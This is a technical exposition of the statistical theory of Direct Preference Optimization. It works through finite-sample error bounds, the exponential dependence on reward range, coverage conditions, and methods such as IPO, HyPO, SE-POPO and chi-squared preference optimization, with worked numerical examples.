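Kim and colleagues also give a separate bound for other norms, including the Euclidean norm. The hardest base policy for those norms makes a single response very rare, so only one parameter is difficult to learn. That bound grows faster with $R$, but $d$ cancels, so it does not show how the error depends on $d$. All of their lower bounds apply to learners that keep sampling from the base policy. A learner that can request comparisons of responses from its updated policy may not be subject to them, because responses that were rare at first can become common.

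## Turning the bound into a number of preference pairs

Take $\beta=0.1$, $B=10$, $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, with a ridge small enough to ignore. The largest log-odds allowed are then $4\beta B=4$, at which the better response wins 98% of comparisons. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is $s=0.01766$, so the bound of Xu and colleagues becomes

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{4}{0.1\times0.01766}\sqrt{\frac{10+\log 20}{n}}\;\approx\;\frac{8{,}160}{\sqrt n}.$$

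The assumptions alone cap the data-weighted error at 40, because two parameters in the ball are at most 20 apart and a feature difference has norm at most 2. The theorem's bound is below 40 only when $n$ is larger than $(8{,}164/40)^2$, or about 42,000 pairs. With 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, and everything else unchanged, the threshold is about 13 million pairs.

The Euclidean version needs even more data. Feature differences of norm at most 2 give a covariance matrix with trace at most 4, so with ten directions its smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.4. Even with the best choice of pairs, the Euclidean bound is therefore at least $12{,}900/\sqrt n$. It falls below its trivial limit of 20 only with more than about 417,000 pairs.

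### Why the typical error is much smaller

If the annotators' choices are close to even, the large-sample limit gives a root-mean-square error of $\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{d/n}\approx 63/\sqrt n$. The guarantee is 129 times as large, for three reasons:

- The proof assigns every pair the smallest possible curvature, 0.0177, although the curvature is 0.25 when choices are even. This costs a factor of 14.2.
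- The two avoidable steps noted in the derivation cost a factor of 2 each.
- The proof covers 95% of datasets and rounds the resulting expression up. The confidence level accounts for a factor of 1.64 and the rounding for 1.39.

The bound's only advantage over the typical error is that it comes with a confidence level. The table compares sample sizes at the same 95% confidence level. The target in the table is the root-mean-square error of the predicted log-odds, which is $\beta$ times the data-weighted error. An error of 0.5 would turn a true preference of 50% into a predicted 62%.

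| Target error in log-odds | Bound of Xu and colleagues | Same proof without the avoidable factors of 2, 2 and 1.39 | Large-sample approximation, even choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667,000 pairs | 21,600 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 million | 86,300 | 293 |
| 0.1 | 67 million | 2.2 million | 7,320 |

The tighter reward-learning bound of Chen and colleagues, rewritten for DPO, is about $3{,}080/\sqrt n$, which gives sample sizes between those in the first two columns. It still uses the smallest curvature over all pairs. The last column is only an approximation, and 73 pairs are probably too few for it to be accurate with ten parameters. For planning a dataset, the approximation is still closer to what one should expect, if the assumptions hold and few comparisons are lopsided.

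### Bounded features

The proof uses only the product of the limit on the features and the limit on the parameters. Doubling every feature and halving every parameter changes neither this product nor any policy.

Without a limit on the length of the feature differences, a few extreme pairs can dominate the data-weighted error. Suppose there is one parameter, $\beta=1$, and $\theta^*-\theta_0=1$. If every feature difference is 1, the expected squared error is about $5.1/n$ in large samples. If 1% of the differences are 20 instead, the expected squared error rises to $25.6/n$. The outcomes of those comparisons are practically certain, so they provide almost no information about $\theta^*$, but the norm gives each of them 400 times the weight of an ordinary pair. Longer extreme differences would raise the error further.

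A strict limit on feature length is sufficient but not necessary. Results for logistic regression cover Gaussian features, which have no maximum length, because very long ones are rare.

### Bounded parameters and separable data

The radius $B$ keeps the curvature away from zero, and it also ensures that the loss has a minimizer. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain when an unconstrained minimizer exists. If the features span every direction, it exists exactly when the data are not linearly separated. For DPO, the data are separated if some nonzero direction $v$ satisfies

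$$v^\top z_i\ge 0\qquad\text{for every pair } i.$$

Moving $\theta$ along $v$ never raises the loss on any pair and lowers it on every pair where the product is positive. The loss therefore keeps falling as the parameters go to infinity.

When a response is rare, unconstrained DPO can easily drive its probability to zero. In the three-response example, suppose 200 comparisons include only two between $a$ and $c$ and two between $b$ and $c$. Response $c$ loses all four with probability 41%. If it does, DPO gives $c$ probability zero, although the optimal policy gives it 1.6%. A larger $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the log-ratio difference grows, for any positive $\beta$.

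*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies this weakness of DPO and proposes identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss whose target is a log-ratio difference of $1/(2\beta)$ between the preferred response and the other one. At $\beta=0.1$ that target is 5, even if all annotators agree. However, DPO's error bound does not apply to IPO, because IPO estimates a different quantity under the Bradley-Terry model. For the same $\beta$ and two responses whose rewards differ by 1, DPO converges to a log-ratio difference of 10 and IPO to 2.3.

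Restricting the parameters to a ball also keeps the estimate finite, but if the data are separated, the estimate lies on the ball's boundary and its length depends on $B$. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example that shows how far off the estimate can be. All but one of $N$ prompts have the same feature difference, and the true reward difference is 6.9 on every prompt. With $N=1{,}000$ and 50 labels on randomly chosen prompts, there is at least a 90% chance that annotators never see the odd prompt and that all 50 labels agree. In that case, the estimate is 13.8 on the common prompts and $-6.9$ on the odd one, where it picks the wrong response. The estimate is too large on the common prompts because all the labels agree, and it has the wrong sign on the odd prompt because no prompt in the dataset gives information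 about the other feature direction.

### How the temperature enters

The effect of $\beta$ depends on whether $B$ or the true reward is held fixed. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ to 0.05 with $B$ fixed lowers the bound from $8{,}160/\sqrt n$ to $2{,}750/\sqrt n$, but it also halves the largest reward difference the ball allows. If the true rewards span the original range, $\theta^*$ lies outside the ball and the theorem no longer applies.

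Keeping the same range of rewards requires $B=20$, which gives a bound of $16{,}300/\sqrt n$ on the error of the policy parameter. The bound on the error of the implicit reward stays at about $816/\sqrt n$.

The exponential constant therefore depends on the reward range, $R_{\max}$, the largest difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. If the ball is no larger than necessary, the factor $1/s$ is roughly $e^{R_{\max}}$ when $R_{\max}$ is large, and the required sample size contains the square of this factor. For instance, doubling $R_{\max}$ from 4 to 8 multiplies the number of pairs in the bound by about 2,800.

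### Is the exponential constant real?

Part of it comes from the proof, which gives the squared error a factor of $1/s$ that is absent from the large-sample limit. Other measures of error are even less sensitive to the reward range. Chardon and colleagues recall the classical result that $2n$ times the excess logistic risk approaches a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The excess risk is therefore about $d/(2n)$ for large $n$, whatever the reward range, though the range affects how large $n$ must be.

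Finite-sample results depend on how the features are distributed. Let $m$ be the length of the true coefficient vector, $\beta\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|$. For features with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian, Chardon and colleagues use earlier work to show that the excess risk is at most $e^{cm}d/n$ once $n\ge e^{cm}d$, for some constant $c$. For standard Gaussian features, they credit Ostrovskii and Bach with a bound of order $m^3d\log(1/\delta)/n$, which requires a sample size of order $m^8d\log(1/\delta)$, up to logarithms of $m$. Chardon and colleagues' own analysis lowers both powers of $m$.

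Gaussian features help because they always produce some close comparisons. The log-odds have standard deviation $m$, so a share of pairs proportional to $1/m$ has log-odds near zero. At $m=10$, the average slope of the sigmoid is about 0.04, compared with 0.000045 at log-odds of 10. The proof for DPO does not use these informative pairs.

However, a dataset may contain no close comparisons, and Chardon and colleagues note that some exponential dependence is unavoidable if one assumes only light tails. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 8 and 0, and annotators compare the first two only with the third. In 10,000 comparisons each, the best response loses about 0.5 times on average and the second-best about 3 times, so ranking them reliably takes tens of thousands of labels. If annotators compared the two directly, the best response would win 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would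 usually be enough.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, an ensemble version of DPO whose sample size grows as $e^{R_{\max}}$. The paper describes the exponential dependence as conjectured to be unavoidable offline, where the dataset is fixed in advance, and cites Das and colleagues for the conjecture. The citation is weak support because Das and colleagues say only that they believe their own dependence is tight, and their method chooses prompts and responses during data collection.

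A small example gives stronger support in the case of the regularized gap. Let $\beta=1$, and suppose annotators repeatedly compare two responses, $a$ and $b$. The reference policy assigns $a$ probability about $e^{-10}$. If the reward of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by 10, the optimal policy chooses each half the time. If it exceeds it by 12, the optimal policy chooses $a$ 88% of the time. In the first case $b$ wins once in 22,000 comparisons, and in the second once in 163,000. With 1,000 labels, annotators will almost certainly prefer $a$ every time in both cases, so no method can determine which policy is optimal. Any policy it returns has a regularized gap of at least 0.09 in one of the two cases. Replacing 10 and 12 with $R$ and $R+2$ shows that the required number of labels grows as $e^R$.

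Collecting data online would not help here, because there is no third response to compare. The example depends on the KL penalty, which makes the exact size of the reward difference matter. For the unregularized gap against the reward maximizer, the learner only needs to know that $a$ is better, which it can learn from a few labels.

### Online methods with a polynomial dependence

The unregularized gap is the measure used by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, a separate paper from the one on reward learning cited above. Their online algorithm, SE-POPO, reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples of order

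$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to further logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The temperature must shrink toward zero as the number of samples grows. The main theorem also assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in $d$ features. The log-linear policies used for DPO make the log-odds linear instead.

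SE-POPO works in about $R_{\max}$ rounds. In each round, one response comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed opponent, initially the reference policy. The algorithm adds a bonus to the DPO loss that favors policies likely to beat this opponent. Even against a weak opponent, the round produces a policy with reward higher by a constant amount, and that policy becomes the next opponent. After enough rounds, the opponent is good enough that comparisons are no longer lopsided. A difference in win probability then translates into a difference in reward with a factor proportional to $R_{\max}$ instead of $e^{R_{\max}}$.

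The polynomial is an advantage mainly when the reward range is large. Ignoring constants, $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than $e^{R_{\max}}$ for ranges between about 2 and 21. It is smaller than the $e^{2R_{\max}}$ implied by the parameter bound once the range exceeds about 7.

The paper also tests its explanation with ordinary iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After the third round, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2% when both responses were drawn from the latest policy, compared with 89.4% when one was drawn from the initial model. This fits the argument about lopsided comparisons, but it does not measure how the sample size grows with $R_{\max}$.

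Some online results avoid the exponential by measuring a different error. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses preference regret, which measures shortfalls in the probability of winning comparisons. A large reward difference can produce a tiny difference in that probability, so a small preference regret does not by itself imply a small reward gap.

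### Deterministic preferences

If annotators always choose the response with the higher reward, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite $\theta^*$ satisfies the Bradley-Terry model and the error bound does not apply. But deterministic labels can allow faster learning when the parameter is defined differently.

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies how to estimate an unknown continuous distribution $p_{\theta^*}$ from $n$ pairs of independent draws, each with a preference label. The reward of a draw is its log-probability under $p_{\theta^*}$. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, the same order as without labels, but with a somewhat smaller variance. If the labels are deterministic, any parameter consistent with all of them has an error of order $1/n$, up to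 logarithmic factors, and the paper proves a lower bound that matches this dependence on $n$.

A normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1 shows why convergence is fast. The draw closer to the mean has the higher probability, so we can tell from each label which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. The number of midpoints near the mean grows in proportion to the number of pairs, $n$, and the nearest one on each side is about $1.8/n$ away. With 1,000 pairs, we can therefore narrow the mean down to an interval about 0.0035 long. By comparison, the average of the same 2,000 draws has a typical error of 0.022.

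This result needs several conditions:

- Any other parameter must disagree with $\theta^*$ about some pairs that actually occur.
- The labels must be informative in every direction of the parameter space.
- Pairs that nearly pin down the parameter must occur with positive density.
- A linear approximation to the preferences must never rule out more parameters than the true preferences do.

Gaussian distributions with known covariance and Laplace distributions with known scale satisfy these conditions, but exponential distributions do not, because the draws have the same ranking under every parameter value.

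The fast rate also depends on the estimator. Jourdan and colleagues show that minimizing the logistic loss plus the negative log-likelihood of the draws still gives an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ when labels are deterministic. That second term keeps the estimate finite. DPO's loss lacks it, so DPO's unconstrained estimate diverges when labels are deterministic.

In simulations with Gaussian data and up to 10,000 pairs, the two predicted rates appeared in one dimension. In 20 dimensions, arbitrary parameters consistent with the labels performed poorly at small sample sizes. Choosing the most likely of the consistent parameters worked best throughout. For Gaussian data, the upper bound on the error scales as $d^{3/2}/n$ once $n$ is much larger than $d^2$, while the lower bound scales as $d/n$, so the exact dependence on dimension remains open.

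Jourdan and colleagues do not claim their estimator applies directly to training language models. In offline DPO, the responses come from a fixed sampling policy, whereas their draws come from the distribution being estimated. They suggest their setting describes the limit of repeated online training, in which each model generates the responses for the next round.

Language models also choose from a discrete set of responses, so deterministic labels may never identify the parameter. In the three-response example, such labels show that $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ is better than $c$. With a uniform reference policy, the parameters $(2,0,-2)$ and $(20,0,-20)$ both fit this order, and more labels cannot distinguish them.

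## From parameter error to policy quality: the coverage condition

The bounds so far concern parameters and predicted labels, but developers care about the responses the trained policy generates. How much a parameter error degrades those responses depends on how well the compared pairs represent them.

### The regularized gap as a KL divergence

The derivation of DPO showed that $J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, so the regularized gap is

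$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

This identity holds for every policy, log-linear or not, and whatever method produced it.

For log-linear policies the divergence has a simple form. Let $A(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\log\sum_y\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$. The gradient of $A$ is the mean feature vector under $\pi_\theta$, and its second derivative is $V_\theta=\mathbb E_x\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(x,y)]$. With $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, writing out the KL divergence and applying Taylor's theorem gives

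$$\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat\theta}\|\pi_{\theta^*})=A(\theta^*)-A(\hat\theta)+\nabla A(\hat\theta)^\top\Delta=\tfrac12\Delta^\top V_{\tilde\theta}\,\Delta$$

for some $\tilde\theta$ between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. The regularized gap is therefore quadratic in the parameter error.

The parameter bound controls $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta$, however, and the gap contains $V_{\tilde\theta}$ instead of $\Sigma$. If each pair consists of two independent draws from a sampling policy $\mu$, then $\Sigma=2\,\mathbb E_x\mathrm{Cov}_\mu[\phi]$. Let the coverage number $\kappa$ be the smallest number such that

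$$2\,v^\top V_\theta v\le\kappa\,v^\top\Sigma v$$

for every direction $v$ and every $\theta$ between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\beta\kappa}{4}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2.$$

The coverage number is about 1 when the learned, optimal and sampling policies are close. It is infinite if the policies' responses differ in some direction in which the compared responses never differ.

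With near-even labels, the expected squared data-weighted error is about $4d/(\beta^2n)$, so the expected gap is at most about $\kappa d/(\beta n)$. A parameter error of order $n^{-1/2}$ thus produces a gap of order $1/n$. In the earlier setting with $\beta=0.1$, $B=10$ and $d=10$, the bound on the expected gap is about $100\kappa/n$. The finite-sample theorem of Xu and colleagues guarantees only that the gap is at most about $1.67\times10^6\,\kappa/n$. Since the gap between any two policies in the ball is at most 4, this guarantee is informative only when $n$ exceeds about $417{,}000\,\kappa$ pairs.

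### The unregularized gap

Expected reward has gradient $V_\theta\,\omega$ when the true reward is $\omega^\top\phi$. This gradient is generally not zero at $\theta^*$, so the unregularized gap against $\pi^*$ is approximately linear in the error:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}r^*-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}r^*\approx-\Delta^\top V_{\theta^*}\omega.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most $\|\Delta\|_{V_{\theta^*}}$ times the standard deviation of the reward under $\pi^*$ for a given prompt. For the estimate $(1.85,0.15,-2)$ in the earlier table, the formula gives 0.034, and the exact gap is 0.038.

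Developers may instead want to compete with some high-reward policy $\pi_c$ that ignores the KL penalty. Adding and subtracting the penalties gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_c}r^*-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}r^*\le J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)+\beta K,\qquad K=\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

With a gap of $\kappa d/(\beta n)$, the right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{\kappa d/(nK)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\kappa dK/n}$, so the rate is back to $n^{-1/2}$. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difference between the two measures. Reaching an unregularized gap of $\varepsilon$ takes at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, whereas order $1/\varepsilon$ can be enough for a regularized gap of the same size.

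This calculation treats $\kappa$ as fixed, but $\kappa$ can grow exponentially as $\beta$ falls, which is the main difficulty for DPO in what follows.

### One rare response

Suppose one prompt has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with its own feature. The sampling policy produces them with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Annotators label 10,000 pairs and prefer each response in a pair about half the time. We set $\beta=0.1$.

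About 4,900 pairs compare $a$ with $b$, and about 198 pairs compare $c$ with one of the others. The remaining 4,900 or so contain the same response twice and carry no information. When choices are near even, a reward difference estimated from $m$ comparisons has a standard error of $2/\sqrt m$, which is about 0.03 for $a$ against $b$ and 0.14 for $c$ against the other two.

DPO's policy depends on the reward error divided by $\beta$. A reward error of one standard error changes the odds of $a$ against $b$ by a factor of $e^{0.28}\approx1.3$, but changes the odds of $c$ against the others by a factor of $e^{1.42}\approx4$.

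How much this matters depends on the optimal policy. Suppose all three rewards are equal. If the reference policy is also the sampling policy, the optimal policy equals both, $\kappa$ is about 1, and the expected gap is about $d/(\beta n)=0.002$, where $d=2$ because adding a constant to all parameters changes nothing. If the reference policy is uniform, so is the optimal policy. The covariance ratio is then 22 in the direction that separates $c$ from the rest and 0.67 in the direction that separates $a$ from $b$. Using their average, 11.6, the quadratic approximation to the expected gap is 0.023, even though the dataset and parameter errors are the same as in the first case. Collecting more comparisons that involve $c$ would reduce this gap faster than collecting more pairs of the same kind.

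### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Much of the literature measures coverage with probabilities instead of features. For a policy $\pi$, define

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C_\infty(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The average ratio $C(\pi)$ is never larger than the maximum $C_\infty(\pi)$. Single-policy concentrability is either quantity evaluated at one target policy, and all-policy concentrability is the largest value of that quantity over the policy class.

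The coverage coefficient $C$ can differ greatly between policies. In the example with a uniform reference policy, suppose the reward of $c$ is 0.3 lower than that of the other responses. Annotators still choose $c$ 43% of the time, but the optimal policy produces it with probability only 0.024. Then $C(\pi^*)=1.02$, while a policy that always produces $c$ has $C=100$.

Density ratios can make coverage look worse than it is. The covariance ratio for a policy never exceeds its $C_\infty$, but it can be much smaller when responses share features. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with features $\phi(y_1)=(1,0)$, $\phi(y_2)=(\frac12,\frac12)$ and $\phi(y_3)=(0,1)$, where the data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Any policy that can produce $y_3$ has an infinite density ratio. Yet the feature difference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is just twice the one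 between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the observed pairs also determine the reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_3$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often in the data, $\kappa$ is at most 4 for every policy.

Song and colleagues use this example to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. This can be desirable here, because the probability moves to a better response that is not in the data. (The reward vector they print, $(10,1)$, makes the unseen response the worst of the three. Swapping its entries gives the behavior they describe.) In a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 pairs drawn from half of the responses, both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was unseen. When each response had its own feature, DPO also raised the average probability of unseen responses, but the data contained no information about which of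 them were good.

### A policy that is accurate on the data and has value minus infinity

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference policy, which is also their sampling policy, has a bounded density ratio to every possible policy. Their counterexample has three responses with separate probabilities, and the reference policy never produces $y_3$. Suppose DPO's implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. The following policy meets this condition:

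$$\pi(y_i)=\pi^*(y_i)\,e^{-\epsilon/\beta}\ \text{ for } i=1,2,\qquad \pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\epsilon/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward error of only 0.01, this policy produces $y_3$ 9.5% of the time. Because the reference policy gives $y_3$ probability zero, the KL penalty is infinite and $J(\pi)=-\infty$. Yet the policy has the same DPO loss as $\pi^*$, because the loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$, which is the same under both policies. Any amount of probability less than all of it can move to $y_3$ without changing the loss, as long as this ratio stays fixed.

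The infinite value overstates the practical danger, since a language model gives every response some positive probability. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were one in a million and all rewards were equal, producing $y_3$ 9.5% of the time would lower the regularized objective by about 0.10, and producing it every time would lower it by 1.4. In general, the gap cannot exceed the reward range plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the global coverage constant.

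When global coverage holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, Song and colleagues show that DPO's regularized gap is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\,\epsilon$. If the reward error $\epsilon$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, this bound is also of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is slower than the $1/n$ rate above. The rate is slower because the proof bounds the reward errors under $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ separately, even though they largely cancel when the two policies are close.

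RLHF needs less coverage in their analysis because they assume a bounded reward model, with $|\hat r|\le R'$. The RLHF policy maximizes the estimated reward minus the KL penalty, so it must do at least as well on that objective as the reference policy does. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The reference policy therefore has to cover only the policies within this KL distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model could break RLHF in the same way. They justify treating the two methods differently by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's output, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward.

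The separation thus depends on both the bound on rewards and training with fresh responses. It does not show that RLHF copes well with poor coverage, because with $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20, and the density ratio of an RLHF policy can be as large as $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that both offline DPO and offline RLHF need data that cover the entire space of prompts and responses uniformly.

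### What bounded log-ratios cost

The counterexample requires an infinite log-ratio between the policy and the reference, so any finite bound on log-ratios excludes it. The standard assumptions for log-linear policies already provide one, because they keep the log-ratio of any two policies in the class between $-4B$ and $4B$. Song and colleagues also show that DPO needs no more coverage than RLHF if one first removes every policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds $2R'/\beta$.

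However, the limit must be loose enough to allow the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the density ratio of $\pi^*$ to the reference can be of order $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. With $R_{\max}=1$, this is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta=0.05$. Any policy class that contains $\pi^*$ then has an all-policy concentrability at least that large. A larger $\beta$ would keep the ratio small, but it would also keep the policy close to the reference and lower its reward.

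Checking every language model in a class is impossible, so Song and colleagues propose an approximation, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It adds a KL penalty to DPO's loss, estimated from fresh, unlabeled responses from the current policy. They tested it by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO's summaries beat human-written ones in 50.5% of comparisons, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. HyPO's win rate was still below that of online RLHF, which suggests that coverage does not explain the whole difference between DPO and online RLHF.

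### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

In the example where $c$ has a reward 0.3 below the others, suppose DPO's estimate of $c$'s reward is off by two standard errors. If the estimate is too high, the policy produces $c$ with probability 0.30 instead of 0.024, and the regularized gap is 0.052. If the estimate is too low by the same amount, the probability falls to 0.0014 and the gap is 0.0019. The gap from the overestimate is 27 times as large because a policy can lose little by avoiding a response that it should rarely produce.

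Pessimistic methods exploit this asymmetry by lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered responses, so that most errors are underestimates. The required sample size then depends on how well the data cover one good policy instead of every policy in the class.

Plain DPO also reaches this state eventually if the problem and $\beta$ stay fixed. Once the reward errors are well below $\beta$, the learned policy is close to $\pi^*$, and the quadratic formula involves only the covariance at $\pi^*$. For a response with its own feature and near-even labels, reaching errors this small takes many more than $4/\beta^2$ comparisons (400 at $\beta=0.1$). The rare response above appears in only 198 comparisons. All-policy concentrability matters until the errors are this small, and it keeps mattering if $\beta$ shrinks as the dataset grows.

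Zhao and colleagues prove a rate for a pessimistic method in a related problem, where the learner observes noisy rewards. The method fits a reward function, subtracts a bonus that is larger where the data say less, and computes the optimal policy for the result. To reach a regularized gap of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N}{\beta\,\varepsilon},$$

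up to logarithmic factors, where $\log\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average of $\phi^\top(\mathbb E_\mu\phi\phi^\top)^{-1}\phi$ over responses from the optimal policy. It equals $d$ when the optimal policy is the sampling policy. Since $\log\mathcal N$ is also of order $d$, the guarantee then contains $d^2$, against $d$ in the large-sample calculation for DPO. They extend the method to pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

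Their lower bound has $C_\infty(\pi^*)$ in place of $D^2_{\pi^*}$, so no method can entirely avoid depending on single-policy coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes single-policy concentrability as both necessary and sufficient in this setting. The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, because the two coverage numbers can differ by a factor as large as the number of prompts times the number of responses.

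The dependence on coverage comes from the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues also study penalties with stronger curvature, such as the chi-squared divergence, and find that the required sample size then no longer depends on coverage, even without pessimism. But they measure the gap in an objective that contains the stronger penalty, so their results do not reduce the sample size needed for DPO's own objective.

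### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn the stronger penalty into a practical method for preferences, chi-squared preference optimization. It changes one function in DPO's loss. Where DPO takes the logarithm of the density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the new loss uses

$$\varphi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The loss also clips the resulting reward difference to lie between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$. The function $\varphi$ comes from penalizing the sum of the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence,

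$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2.$$

The logarithmic term keeps the derivation of DPO valid, and the linear term provides the pessimism. Under the new penalty, the density ratio of the optimal policy is at most of order $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 11 instead of 22,000.

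Chi-squared divergence suits the problem because it measures how far reward errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data. If the sampling policy is the reference policy, then $C(\pi)=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences on the sampled pairs. The corresponding error under another policy $\pi$ is at most about $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, the unregularized gap against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is then at most

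$$\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\,\epsilon+\beta\,C(\pi_c)+\Big[\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\,\epsilon-\beta\,C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket never exceeds $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however poorly the data cover the learned policy. This is how all-policy concentrability drops out of the bound. A KL penalty could not cancel the error in the same way, because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Choosing $\beta$ proportional to $\epsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}$ balances the remaining terms. The resulting theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

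$$\mathbb E_{\pi_c}r^*-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}r^*\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the implicit reward differences. The policies may be neural networks. The theorem needs the following conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, which can be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can rely on single-policy concentrability alone.
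- The sampling policy is the reference policy.
- The class contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty.
- The developer knows $C(\pi_c)$ well enough to choose $\beta$. Without that knowledge, the bound contains $C(\pi_c)$ instead of its square root.

### How much of the failure can tuning repair?

Huang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of plain DPO with an example that has four responses. The reference policy gives $a_0$ probability $\frac12$, gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ probability $\frac1{2n}$ each, and gives $a_3$ the rest. Response $a_0$ has reward $\frac12$ and $a_3$ has reward 0. One of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has reward 1 and the other 0, and the learner must find out which. With probability about 13.5%, neither appears in any of the $n$ pairs. Maximum likelihood then has two equally good solutions, and Huang and colleagues assume that the learner picks the wrong one.

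No method could find the best response from such data, but $a_0$ is well covered ($C=2$), so a good method should do about as well as always choosing it. With $n=10{,}000$ and $a_1$ as the good rare response, DPO at $\beta=0.05$ puts 69% of its probability on the worthless $a_2$ and earns 0.34 less than $a_0$. Chi-squared preference optimization, at the smaller $\beta=0.01$, puts 0.24% on $a_2$ and earns about 0.001 less than $a_0$.

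However, DPO performs well in this example when $\beta$ is well tuned. At $\beta=1/\log n$, or 0.11, it loses only about $1/\sqrt n=0.01$. Huang and colleagues therefore need a more elaborate construction to cover every $\beta$. There, the loss stays above a constant when $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$ and is at least of order $1/\log n$ when $\beta$ is larger, each with at least constant probability. The result also covers DPO with an added term that raises the likelihood of sampled responses. The guarantees for that remedy require a convex policy or reward class.

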